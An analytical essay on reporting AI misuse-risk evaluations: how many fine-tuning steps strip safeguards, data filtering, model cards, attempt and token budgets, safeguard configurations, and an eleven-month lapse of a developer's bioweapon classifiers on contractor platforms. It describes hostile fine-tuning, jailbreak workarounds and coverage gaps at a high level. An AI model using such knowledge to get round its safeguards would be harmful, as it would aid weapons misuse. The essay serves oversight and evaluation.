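The omission probably matters less for cyber than for biology. These models already attempted nearly all the offensive tasks the testers gave them, so removing refusals would add little, as with gpt-oss. Hostile training could still improve their skills, and the newer models may gain more from it than gpt-oss did. In biology, GLM-5.2 still refuses some questions, and nobody has published how well it would answer them without its safeguards.

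An open model that is no more capable than existing ones can still add risk if it makes the same attack much cheaper to attempt, and a capability score may miss this. In the government tests, AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### How much fine-tuning a safeguard survives

Some developers and researchers try to build safeguards that survive modification, a property called tamper resistance. A claim that a model is tamper-resistant means very little unless the developer says how much tampering the model withstood and who did it.

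Casper and colleagues find that attackers can usually undo both standard safety training and methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge within dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning. A step is one update to the weights, based on a batch of examples. Papers proposing stronger defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but the best of those defences have lasted only several hundred steps when attacked by other researchers.

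The two figures are in different units, which makes the gap hard to judge. If each batch contains 32 examples, 300 steps use 9,600 examples, so a developer could report "nearly ten thousand examples" and a critic "only 300 steps" for the same result. Cost is easier to interpret. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A safeguard that fails after that much fine-tuning might discourage a casual user, but it would make no noticeable difference to the attacker in OpenAI's study, who has a budget in the millions. Collecting the right training data may be a bigger obstacle than computing, though nobody knows how much bigger.

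The most promising approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist hostile fine-tuning far better than models that developers patch after training, and perform no worse on unrelated tasks. According to Casper and colleagues, one filtering method used less than 1% of the computing power of training, but it also removed many harmless documents. They conclude that filtering works best for whole fields of science or engineering, and poorly for narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as toxic language.

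The gpt-oss study is a limited counterexample. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets by about half and then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that cut. The two did about equally well in biology. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case where filtering was ineffective. But about half of the data remained, and a model may need to see a fact only a few times to learn it, so the result is stronger evidence against partial filtering than against filtering in general.

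Even thorough filtering only controls what the model knows. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model trained without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a text containing the answers. A claim that relies on filtering therefore has to state whether the tests allowed documents or web search, which a real attacker would probably have.

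A checkable claim might read as follows (the figures are invented):

*An outside team trained the model on 20,000 specialist examples, at a cost of $5,000. Its score on our biology test rose from 22% to 25%, against 48% for an unfiltered model. With web search, the same modified model scored 41%. We tested no larger attack.*

If a developer published only the first two sentences, readers would be much more reassured. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* agrees with Tse and colleagues that a worst-case assessment has to include malicious fine-tuning, but says it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Fine-tuning is also only one kind of tampering. Even a developer that reports the largest attack it tried can't promise that nobody will find a better one.

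### Model cards and the people who build on them

Most people who modify open models mean no harm. They may be adapting a model for a hospital or a less common language, and they rely on its model card to learn what it can do and where it fails. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these models, 498 had a card and 376 had safety-specific fields, but only 106 had an acceptable-use policy. A model's popularity had essentially no relation to how thoroughly its developer had documented it.

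One argument that these model cards fail their readers is that many developers give only a general warning, such as that the model may produce harmful content. They don't describe how they tested the model, how it failed, or the hostile conditions under which its safeguards break down. A hospital that plans to fine-tune the model can't act on such a warning. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, as Qi and colleagues found with GPT-3.5, so the hospital needs to know how much training the safeguards survived and which tests to repeat after fine-tuning.

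Second, the cards often don't say which other models were used in training. For example, Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training Inkling. Without this information, someone building on a model can't tell whose choices shaped its refusals, or whether it might share another model's weaknesses.

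Chae and colleagues measured how thorough the documentation was by counting safety-related keywords. This is a crude measure because a card can mention biological weapons without giving the reader useful information, so the documentation may be worse than their counts suggest. They propose a standard safety card that covers a model's origins and how it behaved under realistic misuse. Critics may object that people ignore mandatory disclosures, but Chae and colleagues reply that the cards are read by developers, who are better placed to use them than ordinary consumers. That seems right, though a better card would do little to slow down an attacker.

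### The developers' case for openness

Developers who publish weights argue that keeping them closed also has drawbacks. Thinking Machines worries that the expertise to train and run strong models will end up in a few laboratories, leaving everyone else less able to understand, adapt or govern them. Tse and colleagues add that organisations can run an open model on their own premises when their data is sensitive, and adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. Thinking Machines also says that safety researchers know how shallow refusal training is only because they could study open weights directly. AISI uses open weights in some of its research.

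Most of these arguments are reasons why a release might be worth its risks. They don't reduce the risks, so they belong in the decision to publish and not in a misuse-risk claim. The argument about defence does bear on the amount of harm. Security teams can run an open model privately and adapt it to find flaws in their own software. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had fine-tuned a model to find and fix such flaws. If defenders repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them, a release could reduce the total harm.

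Thinking Machines acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders gain more. Zhang is less hopeful, since an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to cover them all, and early polling of experts suggests that attackers may have a short-term advantage. The argument that defenders benefit looks even weaker in biology, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software patch.

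A staged release is meant to give defenders a head start. Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3, then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights last. Thinking Machines favours a similar sequence, in which developers can offer hosted fine-tuning before releasing the weights. Each stage gives the developer time to test modified versions while it can still change its plans. But Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, or what should stop a release altogether.

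## Recording tools, scaffolding and effort

OpenAI gave its fine-tuned gpt-oss a web browser but only simple scaffolding for the biology tests. Different choices might have produced different scores from the same weights, and the same is true of closed models. A test score measures a model together with whatever the tester supplied, and at least eight conditions can change the score while the model stays the same.

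| Condition | What to record |
|---|---|
| Web search | On or off, any blocked sites, and any documents the tester supplied |
| Code execution | Software, hardware, and whether the code could reach the internet |
| Specialist biology tools | Name and version of each tool and dataset |
| Scaffolding | Name, version, who wrote it, and whether they tuned it to this test |
| Number of attempts | Attempts per task, and whether the score is the average or the best |
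| Tokens | The limit, the amount used, the reasoning setting and the price that day |
| Time | The limit and the time taken, with human hours listed separately |
| User's skill with AI | Who wrote the prompts, their experience, and whether they could step in |

Tokens are the fragments of text that developers use to measure and charge for what a model reads and writes. The number of tokens used matters as well as the limit. If a model finishes after using 100,000 tokens out of a million, raising the limit alone probably won't help.

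The reasoning setting controls how much a model works through a problem before answering, and developers don't always use the same setting throughout a report. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort, to get an upper bound, but tests safety behaviour at the lowest setting it deploys, because that covers most use. An attacker may well be among the few users who choose the higher setting. Unless refusals are the same at both settings, a reader can't combine the two sets of results to work out what that attacker would get.

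### Tools and scaffolding

The cleanest way to measure what tools add is to run the same model with and without them. Provatas, Self and colleagues (2026) did this in *BioVeil MATRIX* with Biomni, an AI system for biomedical research. On a standard set of biology and chemistry questions used as a proxy for weapons-related knowledge, the underlying model got 74.6% right alone and 78.5% right with Biomni's scaffolding and web search.

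That gain of about 4 points is a net figure. The scaffolded version corrected nearly half of the model's wrong answers, which would have added about 12 points by itself, so it must also have lost about 8 points on questions the model had answered correctly. Scores didn't rise steadily with longer runs. Provatas and colleagues added search and scaffolding together, so we can't tell from their comparison which of the two helped.

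Scaffolding can matter much more when a model has to act and respond to the results. R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* reports that the same model had a near-perfect score with a custom adapter. The benchmark does not measure misuse, but if a misuse test had a gap that large, the two scores would support very different conclusions.

A summary can easily omit the specialist tools a model used. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 open-source tools for designing and folding proteins, and outside laboratories tested its designs for binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. Nearly 50% of the designs worked across 12 targets, compared with a typical 10–15%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes models designing proteins with reasoning and code, and reports laboratory evidence of binding on five targets.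 "The model can design proteins" would fairly summarize both results, but only Anthropic's depends on the user having the right tools and connecting them properly.

Tools can change which model performs best. In another test in the Mythos 5.1 system card, models predicted whether altered shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did best when using reasoning alone, but slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 when models could train on public data about a related virus. Anthropic published both results and doesn't regard the second as a real decline. If it had published only one, readers wouldn't have known that the ranking depended on access to the dataset.

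### How many attempts

Suppose a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent. Its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In what testers call best-of-k scoring, a model passes if any of its k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the model fails all five of five attempts with probability 0.95^5, or about 77%, so its best-of-5 score is about 23%. Its best-of-100 score is over 99%, and 14 attempts are enough for a better than even chance of passing.

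A developer could truthfully report 5%, 23% or 99% for this model. The right figure for a given attacker depends on k, the number of attempts they can make. If they make one attempt at a time, k is the smaller of their budget divided by the cost per attempt and their available time divided by the time per attempt.

| Attacker (invented figures, p = 5%) | One attempt | What runs out first | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
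|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone graduate with $1,000 and six months | $300 of materials, two weeks | Money | 3 | 14% |
| Laboratory group with $100,000 and six months | $300 of materials, two weeks | Time | 13 | 49% |
| Hacker with $1,000 and a week | $10 of tokens, one hour | Money | 100 | Over 99% |

The hacker can test many attempts quickly because a computer can immediately check whether an attack works on a private copy of the target's software. A biologist usually has to run an experiment to find out whether a plan works. A model could write the graduate a hundred plans in an afternoon, but the graduate may not have the expertise to pick the good one. k should therefore count only the attempts an attacker can check.

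Attempts against a live target also risk discovery. Say that each failure carries a 10% chance (d) that the defenders notice and shut the attacker out for good. Even with unlimited money and time, the chance of success is then:

p ÷ [1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)] = 0.05 ÷ 0.145 ≈ 34%

A best-of-100 score would badly overstate what this attacker could do, although it would be about right for the one practising offline.

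The best-of-k formula also gives wrong results when attempts aren't independent. An average success rate of 5% might come from a model that always solves one task in twenty and never solves the other nineteen. Its best-of-100 score would still be 5%. Testers should therefore run the repeated attempts and publish the results for each task, rather than calculate the score from the average.

British and American government testers saw Kimi K3 complete their simulated corporate attack in one of ten attempts. That gives an average score of 10% and a best-of-10 score of 100%. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be from under 1% to about 45%. "One in ten" is the most useful way to report this, since readers can work out both scores and the range from it.

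### A longer attempt or another attempt

Raising the token limit for one attempt is different from allowing more attempts. R&D World reports results from an internal OpenAI benchmark that measures how often a model achieves arbitrary code execution, which means making a target computer run code the attacker chooses. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 1% of the time using around 76,000 output tokens, and about 11% of the time using around 138,000.

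A tester who stopped at the smaller budget would have concluded that Sol could hardly do this task. Two independent short attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would have had a combined chance of about 2% and used more tokens than one longer attempt, which succeeded 11% of the time. For this task, extra tokens seem to have been far more useful for continuing an attempt than for starting another.

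The token budget also affects how much better the next model looks. GPT-6 Astra reached about 39% with around 76,000 tokens, roughly forty times Sol's rate at a similar budget but only three and a half times Sol's rate at the larger budget. An attacker who can pay for the extra tokens therefore gains much less from switching to Astra than the comparison at equal budgets suggests. OpenAI also ran Astra with a special form of access, called Daybreak Blue, rather than the normal production settings, which may explain part of the difference between the models. This is hard to judge because OpenAI hasn't published the benchmark.

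Time is a poor substitute for tokens as a measure of effort. In September 2026, *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real laboratory projects and asked them to decide what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both met about 41% of the grading criteria, but Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Opus took 35. Each model ran once per task in its developer's scaffolding, so the difference in time may reflect the scaffolding or server speed as much as the model.

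### The $50 budget for Mythos 5.1

Outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 system card argued that Anthropic may have given the model too few resources on an RNA design test. The test bears on the company's higher biological threshold, which a model crosses if it can substitute for the world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied the task. The model receives RNA sequences and their measured scores, works out what makes a sequence score well, predicts the scores of other sequences and designs new ones. Anthropic gave the model eight attempts, each with a GPU, up to two hours of tool use and up to one million tokens. Since 2018, Dyno has given the same task to 57 human specialists and told them to spend no more than two to three hours on it.

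The reviewers priced a million tokens at $50, put specialists' pay at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. Their own prices give a bigger gap:

- Two hours at $150 comes to $300, which is 6 times $50.
- Three hours at $250 comes to $750, which is 15 times $50.

The GPU adds to the model's cost, but it would have to cost $50 an hour to bring the lower ratio down to 2, and a single GPU normally rents for far less. Measured by time, however, the humans had at most one and a half times as long as the model. The reviewers are right that the budget was small, but "2 to 10 times" doesn't follow from their figures.

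A gap in dollars doesn't show that the model would have done better with more money. Showing that requires scores at several budgets, which the reviewers asked Anthropic to publish. The system card reports something close, a separate condition in which Anthropic gave each model 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports of attempts by the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, but Anthropic changed all three at once, so the old reports may have helped more than the extra tokens did.

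A larger budget could only have strengthened a result that was already high. Mythos 5.1's predictions beat the 90th percentile of the human specialists, and one of its eight attempts beat the best of them. Anthropic judged the model to be below the threshold mainly because of weaknesses that experts saw elsewhere, such as poor strategic judgement, and the reviewers agreed. Their complaint about the budget matters more for the next model, because a well-resourced team would spend more than $50, and a test capped at that amount is a doubtful guide to what such a team could achieve.

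Some of the 57 specialists in the human baseline may have done the task as early as 2018, with the software available then. Anyone claiming that a model matches specialists should report the year the specialists did the task, the tools they had and the hours they spent.

### One virology test, several scores

The format of the questions can hide a difference between models. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory problems. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reports that OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question when it released o3 in April 2025. On that version, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%.

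After OpenAI's report, SecureBio published a harder version, which it recommends. The model has to pick out every correct statement and no incorrect ones. On this version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have thought o3 was no better than o1 at virology troubleshooting. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version may have been near their ceiling.

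A simplified calculation shows how the harder format can widen the gaps between models' scores. If each question has five statements and a model judges each one independently, a model that is right about 81% of statements gets 0.81^5, or 35%, of whole questions right. At 85%, it gets 44%, so a 4-point improvement on single statements becomes a 9-point improvement on whole questions.

The human baseline also applies only to the test format on which it was measured. Virology experts averaged about 22% on the harder version, so comparing o3's 59% with that figure would overstate the model's lead. By October 2026, OpenAI was using a virology test with multiple correct answers (*GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum*, 2026).

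SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the OpenAI model a score of about 61%. The fairer comparison is with o3's 44%, since comparing it with the 59% from April 2025 would suggest almost no progress in a year and a half. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on an updated version of the test that makes answers harder to guess by shortcuts, which is some reassurance that the score reflects ability in virology.

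Along with the 61% score, SecureBio reports that it switched off the separate biological classifiers, ran the test at least ten times and excluded the questions that the model refused. The score therefore covers only the questions the model answered, and an ordinary user could get a different result.

Even a software update to a test can change its results. When Anthropic updated its own version of the virology test to support newer models' reasoning settings, Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, so a 3-point lead reported by someone else may not be meaningful either.

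### A simulated laboratory with nobody steering

A model's tools can include a laboratory. In work that OpenAI published in February 2026, GPT-5 designed batches of protein-production experiments, a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks carried them out, and the model used the results to plan the next batch. Software checked beforehand that the robots could physically run every design.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a more ambitious test, but in simulation. Turner (2026) quotes the description of it in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. Sequitur Research asked GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and to design a two-stage check of its first findings. This work would take weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, and nobody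 guided it once a run had started. The simulated facility was advanced and well resourced.

It is hard to say which attacker this test fits, but the closest match is a rich group with no scientists, or a customer of a remote laboratory that asks few questions. A lone novice might also have nobody to guide the model, but wouldn't have the facility, so the test may overstate what the novice could do. It may understate what a state programme could do, because the programme might have the facility and would also have biologists who could step in when the model went wrong.

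Results also depend on how faithfully the simulation reproduces the consequences of mistakes. The novices in Hong and colleagues' study worked with real cells, which can die for reasons no one present understands. If the simulator leaves out such failures, a model will look more self-sufficient than it is.

OpenAI calls the test exploratory and says it doesn't yet have a threshold for a concerning result, so readers can't tell what the test contributed to the company's overall verdict. That verdict, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), rates the model High for biological and chemical capability. If OpenAI repeats the test on later models, it should keep the facility and the no-guidance rule the same, or say what it changed.

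### Can a novice get the maximum out of a model?

Critics can argue, with good evidence, that tests like these measure what a skilled AI engineer would get from a model, while most people who might misuse it lack that skill. Novices in the Scale AI study did worse with models than a model did alone. The LabBench agents seldom chose the right next experiment unaided, but one-sentence hints showed that they already had the relevant knowledge. An experienced scientist could easily supply such a hint, but a novice probably couldn't. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 tends to build on whatever framing the user gives it, "such that weak questions produce weak answers". It adds that even expert researchers with long experience of AI struggle to get the most out of its models.

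One way to deal with this is to limit the prompts on purpose. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI had two leading pandemic scientists try to draw dangerous ideas out of a version without safeguards, using minimal, open-ended prompts like those a non-specialist would write. In the passage Turner quotes, the experts report that the model "shows weakness" at this kind of ideation. The finding supports a claim about an unskilled user, but not one about a virologist who knows what to ask or a team that builds scaffolding for the purpose.

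The reply to the critics is that tools and skill spread after release. Good scaffolding may take an engineer a month to write, but a novice can then download it in a minute. Active Site expects that people will become more familiar with AI and that developers will connect it more closely to specialist biology software. Newer models also give more accurate advice, as Rodriguez and colleagues found, so a novice has fewer mistakes to catch.

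A novice can copy an expert's scaffolding, search tools and prompts but may still lack the expert's judgement. The novice still has to notice when the model has invented a dose or ignored a contaminated sample, and no one has shown that better software removes that obstacle. In cyber operations, the gap between engineers and novices will probably close sooner because a program can often check the result.

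A developer can run two tests and publish both results. The first test should use the tools, budget and prompting skill in the attacker's profile, and its result supports a claim about what that attacker can do today. The second should use the best elicitation the testers can manage, and its result is a reasonable forecast of what less skilled people may be able to do later.

The testers' best result is unlikely to be the best anyone will ever get from the model, because an attacker can keep working for as long as the model is available. SecureBio, by contrast, received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, delivered its first findings four days later and its final report on November 13.

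## Stating which safeguards were on and where

Test scores obtained with a model's classifiers switched off, like SecureBio's, don't describe the product that ordinary customers use. Getting from such scores to a verdict on risk can take three different claims, and developers' documents often run them together:

- An ability claim is about the model without safeguards. For example, the model could help a biology graduate plan an attack.
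- A safeguard claim is about the same model with its protections running. For example, classifiers block the answers that the graduate needs.
- A coverage claim is about where the protections run. For example, the classifiers work in every app, API and internal tool that the graduate could reach.

Claims about ability, safeguard strength and coverage each need their own evidence. Uplift trials and expert panels measure ability. Red teaming, in which testers try to get past the safeguards, measures how strong they are. Establishing coverage requires listing every place where the model runs and checking whether the safeguards are on in each. A developer that calls its model safe because it isn't very capable needs only the ability claim. If the model is capable and the developer calls it safe because of its safeguards, it needs both the safeguard claim and the coverage claim, since either can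 be true without the other.

### How the claims changed in 2025

Until spring 2025, the leading AI companies defended their releases by arguing that their models lacked dangerous abilities. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post by AI Lab Watch, a project that scores AI companies on safety, describes how this changed. Between May and August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI (which makes Grok) each said that its most powerful model might be able to help extremists, though not states, make a bioweapon. They now argued that their models were safe because classifiers or filters would block harmful answers and security would stop extremists from stealing the weights.

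Anthropic made both kinds of argument about two models it released together in May 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. In its trial, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%, those who also had Sonnet 4 without safeguards scored 42%, and those who also had Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%. The Opus 4 score was 2.53 times the internet score, slightly below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 for stricter protections. Every participant still ran into critical failures. Anthropic ruled out the need for stricter protections for Sonnet 4, but not for Opus 4.

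Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) argues that models like Sonnet 4 would add little catastrophic risk even if attackers had full access to them. For Opus 4 and its more capable successors, the report instead relies on classifiers, vetting of exempt users and security for the weights.

An argument of the second sort is harder for outsiders to check. Anyone with an API key can give a model a virology test, but only the developer can see whether the classifiers are running on other users' traffic. The published evidence also varied a lot between companies. AI Lab Watch thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had given decent evidence that their safeguards were robust. Anthropic had published a safeguards report in May 2025 with results from human red teaming and automated tests of its classifiers. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards, and xAI had announced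 "filters" without explaining what they were or how well they worked.

AI Lab Watch also wrote that some companies' protections seemed adequate when enabled, but that it was unclear whether the companies had them on all the time. It later emerged that tens of thousands of people had been using Anthropic's models without the biological classifiers since May.

### One model under two names

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1, 2026, have identical weights but different safeguards. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these in Mythos for vetted users.

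The safeguards can affect scores on tests unrelated to misuse. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line coding, TechSpot (2026) reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. Both models have the same weights, so the 5-point gap must come from the safeguards, chance, or some other difference in how Anthropic ran the tests. If the safeguards explain it, Fable's score understates what someone with the weights and no safeguards could do.

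Separate names help, but "Mythos 5.1" still refers to more than one version. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in the summary of its system card as the same model with more permissive safeguards, but writes in the methods section that it "has no safeguards". Anthropic also found that refusals were lowering scores on some biology tests, so even the version without classifiers must have kept some of its refusal training. For those tests, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through training. A reader of the card therefore has to distinguish four versions.

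| Version | Safeguards | What a result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Refusal training and the full classifiers | What the public gets |
| Mythos 5.1 as vetted users get it | Refusal training and relaxed classifiers in an approved field | What a vetted user gets, or a thief with that user's login |
| Mythos 5.1 as tested, final snapshot | Refusal training, apparently no classifiers | Roughly what someone gets after bypassing the classifiers |
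| Earlier helpful-only snapshot | None, though it still refused occasionally | The ability of a slightly earlier model |

Anthropic promises to note clearly which configuration it evaluated, and mostly does. But its card for Mythos 5.1 contradicts itself on the biology tests. The summary of the section on catastrophic risks states that every test in the section used the final snapshot. A couple of pages later, Anthropic explains that several scores, including those from red teaming and the automated tests on known weapons, came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. The later, more detailed account is presumably right.

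The choice of snapshot could affect Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below its higher biological threshold mainly because of weaknesses that experts saw in the model during red teaming. They had generally used the helpful-only snapshot, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of these weaknesses may be more pronounced in that variant. If so, the red teaming understated what the final model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. The error may be small, since Anthropic also saw some of the same weaknesses in the final model, but nobody has published a comparison.

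A report can also make the simpler mistake of naming the wrong system. Two days after releasing the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections of the models' system card. In August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that "Fable 5 could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor. The context shows that Anthropic meant the underlying model, since it was explaining why the product needed safeguards, but the sentence literally means that the public product could help people make biological weapons. A clearer wording would be that the model behind Fable 5 could provide significant uplift to someone who used it without the safeguards.

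The names also don't show every way to reach the model. Anthropic limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users, but the same model powers Claude Security, a tool that scans code for vulnerabilities and is available to every Claude Enterprise customer. Those customers presumably can't ask the model anything they like, but it would still be wrong to write "only vetted users can reach Mythos 5.1" without adding "directly".

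### From hours of effort to expected risk

Suppose a developer reports that its testers found the classifiers very hard to get past. How much risk is left? Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, set out one way to answer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues wrote theirs for a hypothetical developer because they found existing evidence about safeguards "difficult to connect to real-world decisions". The developer goes through four steps:

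1. It has red teams attack the safeguards and estimates how much effort it takes to evade them.
2. It puts that estimate into an uplift model, which calculates how far the extra effort deters people from misusing the AI.
3. It keeps updating the estimate after release, so that it can see the risk rising and respond quickly.
4. It combines the results into a written argument that the risk is low.

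Here is a much simpler version, with invented figures throughout. Say that 100 people a year attempt an attack, and that unrestricted help from the model would raise each one's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%. Then:

extra successes per year = 100 × 0.004 × share of attackers who get the model's help

Without safeguards, every attacker gets the model's help, and the model adds 0.4 successes a year, or one every two and a half years. Suppose the red teams find that evading the safeguards for a whole project takes 300 hours, and the developer estimates that 5% of attackers would put in that much work. The other 95% go ahead without the model's help, so the model adds 0.02 successes a year, or one every 50 years. Suppose also that the developer decided before release to accept no more than 0.05 added successes a year.

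After release, someone publishes a way around the safeguards that takes only 30 hours, and the developer now expects 40% of attackers to persist. While that workaround works, the model adds successes at a rate of 0.16 a year. If it works for d days in a year, the total for that year is:

0.02 + 0.14 × d ÷ 365

This stays within the limit of 0.05 as long as d is at most 78, so the engineers have about eleven weeks to fix the problem. In February, Anthropic said it had taken longer than it hoped to fix workarounds found by its own bug bounty and outside testers, but readers can't tell from that statement whether the delay mattered. A deadline like this one would make such statements easier to judge.

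The least well-supported figure is the share of attackers who would persist, since nobody can run a trial on terrorists. If it were 20% instead of 5%, the model would add 0.08 successes a year and exceed the limit from the start. The hours are also uncertain, because paid testers may be more skilled than a lone novice and less patient than a state. Clymer and colleagues offer their procedure as one of several possible paths. Its final number deserves little trust on its own, but publishing the calculation lets critics change any assumption they doubt.

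So far, the calculation assumes that every attacker runs into the safeguards. Suppose instead that one attacker in ten can reach the model somewhere the safeguards don't run. The share who get its help is then:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145

| Situation (invented figures) | Attackers who get the model's help | Extra successes per year |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 100 of 100 | 0.40 |
| Safeguards that take 300 hours to evade | 5 | 0.02 |
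| The same, while a 30-hour workaround is available | 40 | 0.16 |
| 300-hour safeguards, but one attacker in ten can avoid them | 14.5 | 0.058 |

The uncovered surface nearly triples the risk and puts it over the limit, even though the safeguards are as hard to evade as before. More red teaming of the covered surfaces would not reveal this added risk.

### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic had a gap of this kind while publishing assurances about its safeguards. Like other AI companies, it pays contractors to converse with its models and rate the answers, and uses their feedback in training. The contractors work through what the company calls human feedback platforms.

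In its February 2026 report, Anthropic rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It described classifiers that monitor model inputs and outputs in real time and block dangerous information. It also listed the exemptions from these classifiers: one life sciences company could have up to 10,000, cleared US government users on classified networks had their own service, and other exemptions covered a few hundred people.

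Anthropic wrote in the report that it periodically inventoried its deployed models across surfaces and regularly sent identical test prompts to Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own platform to check that all three blocked the same content. That is a good test, but it covers only the surfaces on the list. The report also went through other ways an attacker might get sustained help, such as buying a jailbreak, exploiting a trusted user's exemption or stealing the weights. Anthropic redacted one item, and none of the others was a surface where the classifiers weren't running.

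The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the fullest account of what Anthropic disclosed in its next risk report, on August 14. The blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic through the human feedback platforms from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

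A flag meant for internal use caused this by switching off both blocking and logging, so nobody reviewed the flagged traffic or could find it later without going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about, and that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one, for instance as a red teamer.

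In February, Anthropic had written that it expected its output classifiers to be down only rarely, and that it would treat any such period as somewhat like one in which a powerful jailbreak was publicly available, but worse. It had earlier estimated that such jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. The classifiers were off on the contractors' platforms every day for eleven months.

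To find out whether anyone had taken advantage, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. The Next Web reports these results:

| Transcripts | Number | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 | Sorted them by origin |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Set them aside |
| From deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | Staff read 30, chosen at random |
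| Everything else | 62 | Staff read all of them |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning they could serve either harmful or legitimate work. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

That conclusion is plausible, but the review is weakest where an attacker would most likely have been. Someone who had taken a red-teaming job to get help with a weapon would have had a good excuse for asking dangerous questions, and their transcripts would have looked much like their colleagues'. Staff read only 30 of those 378 transcripts and found nothing concerning, but at a 95% confidence level the full set could still contain as many as about 35 concerning ones. The review also depended on Sonnet 5 flagging the right conversations.

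The point about short conversations helps only if an attacker needs long ones. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, but admits it has no confident view on whether a single session could be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks one exchange could matter a lot to someone stuck on a particular step. The contractors also averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, so a person could have spread a long project over many short conversations, though nothing suggests that anyone did.

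Anthropic then raised its rating of the risk that its models posed in February from very low to low, explaining that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". As The Next Web also reports, the company thinks the discovery makes it more likely that there are other, similar problems it doesn't know about. That inference seems right, and it is a better reason for changing the rating than anything in the transcripts.

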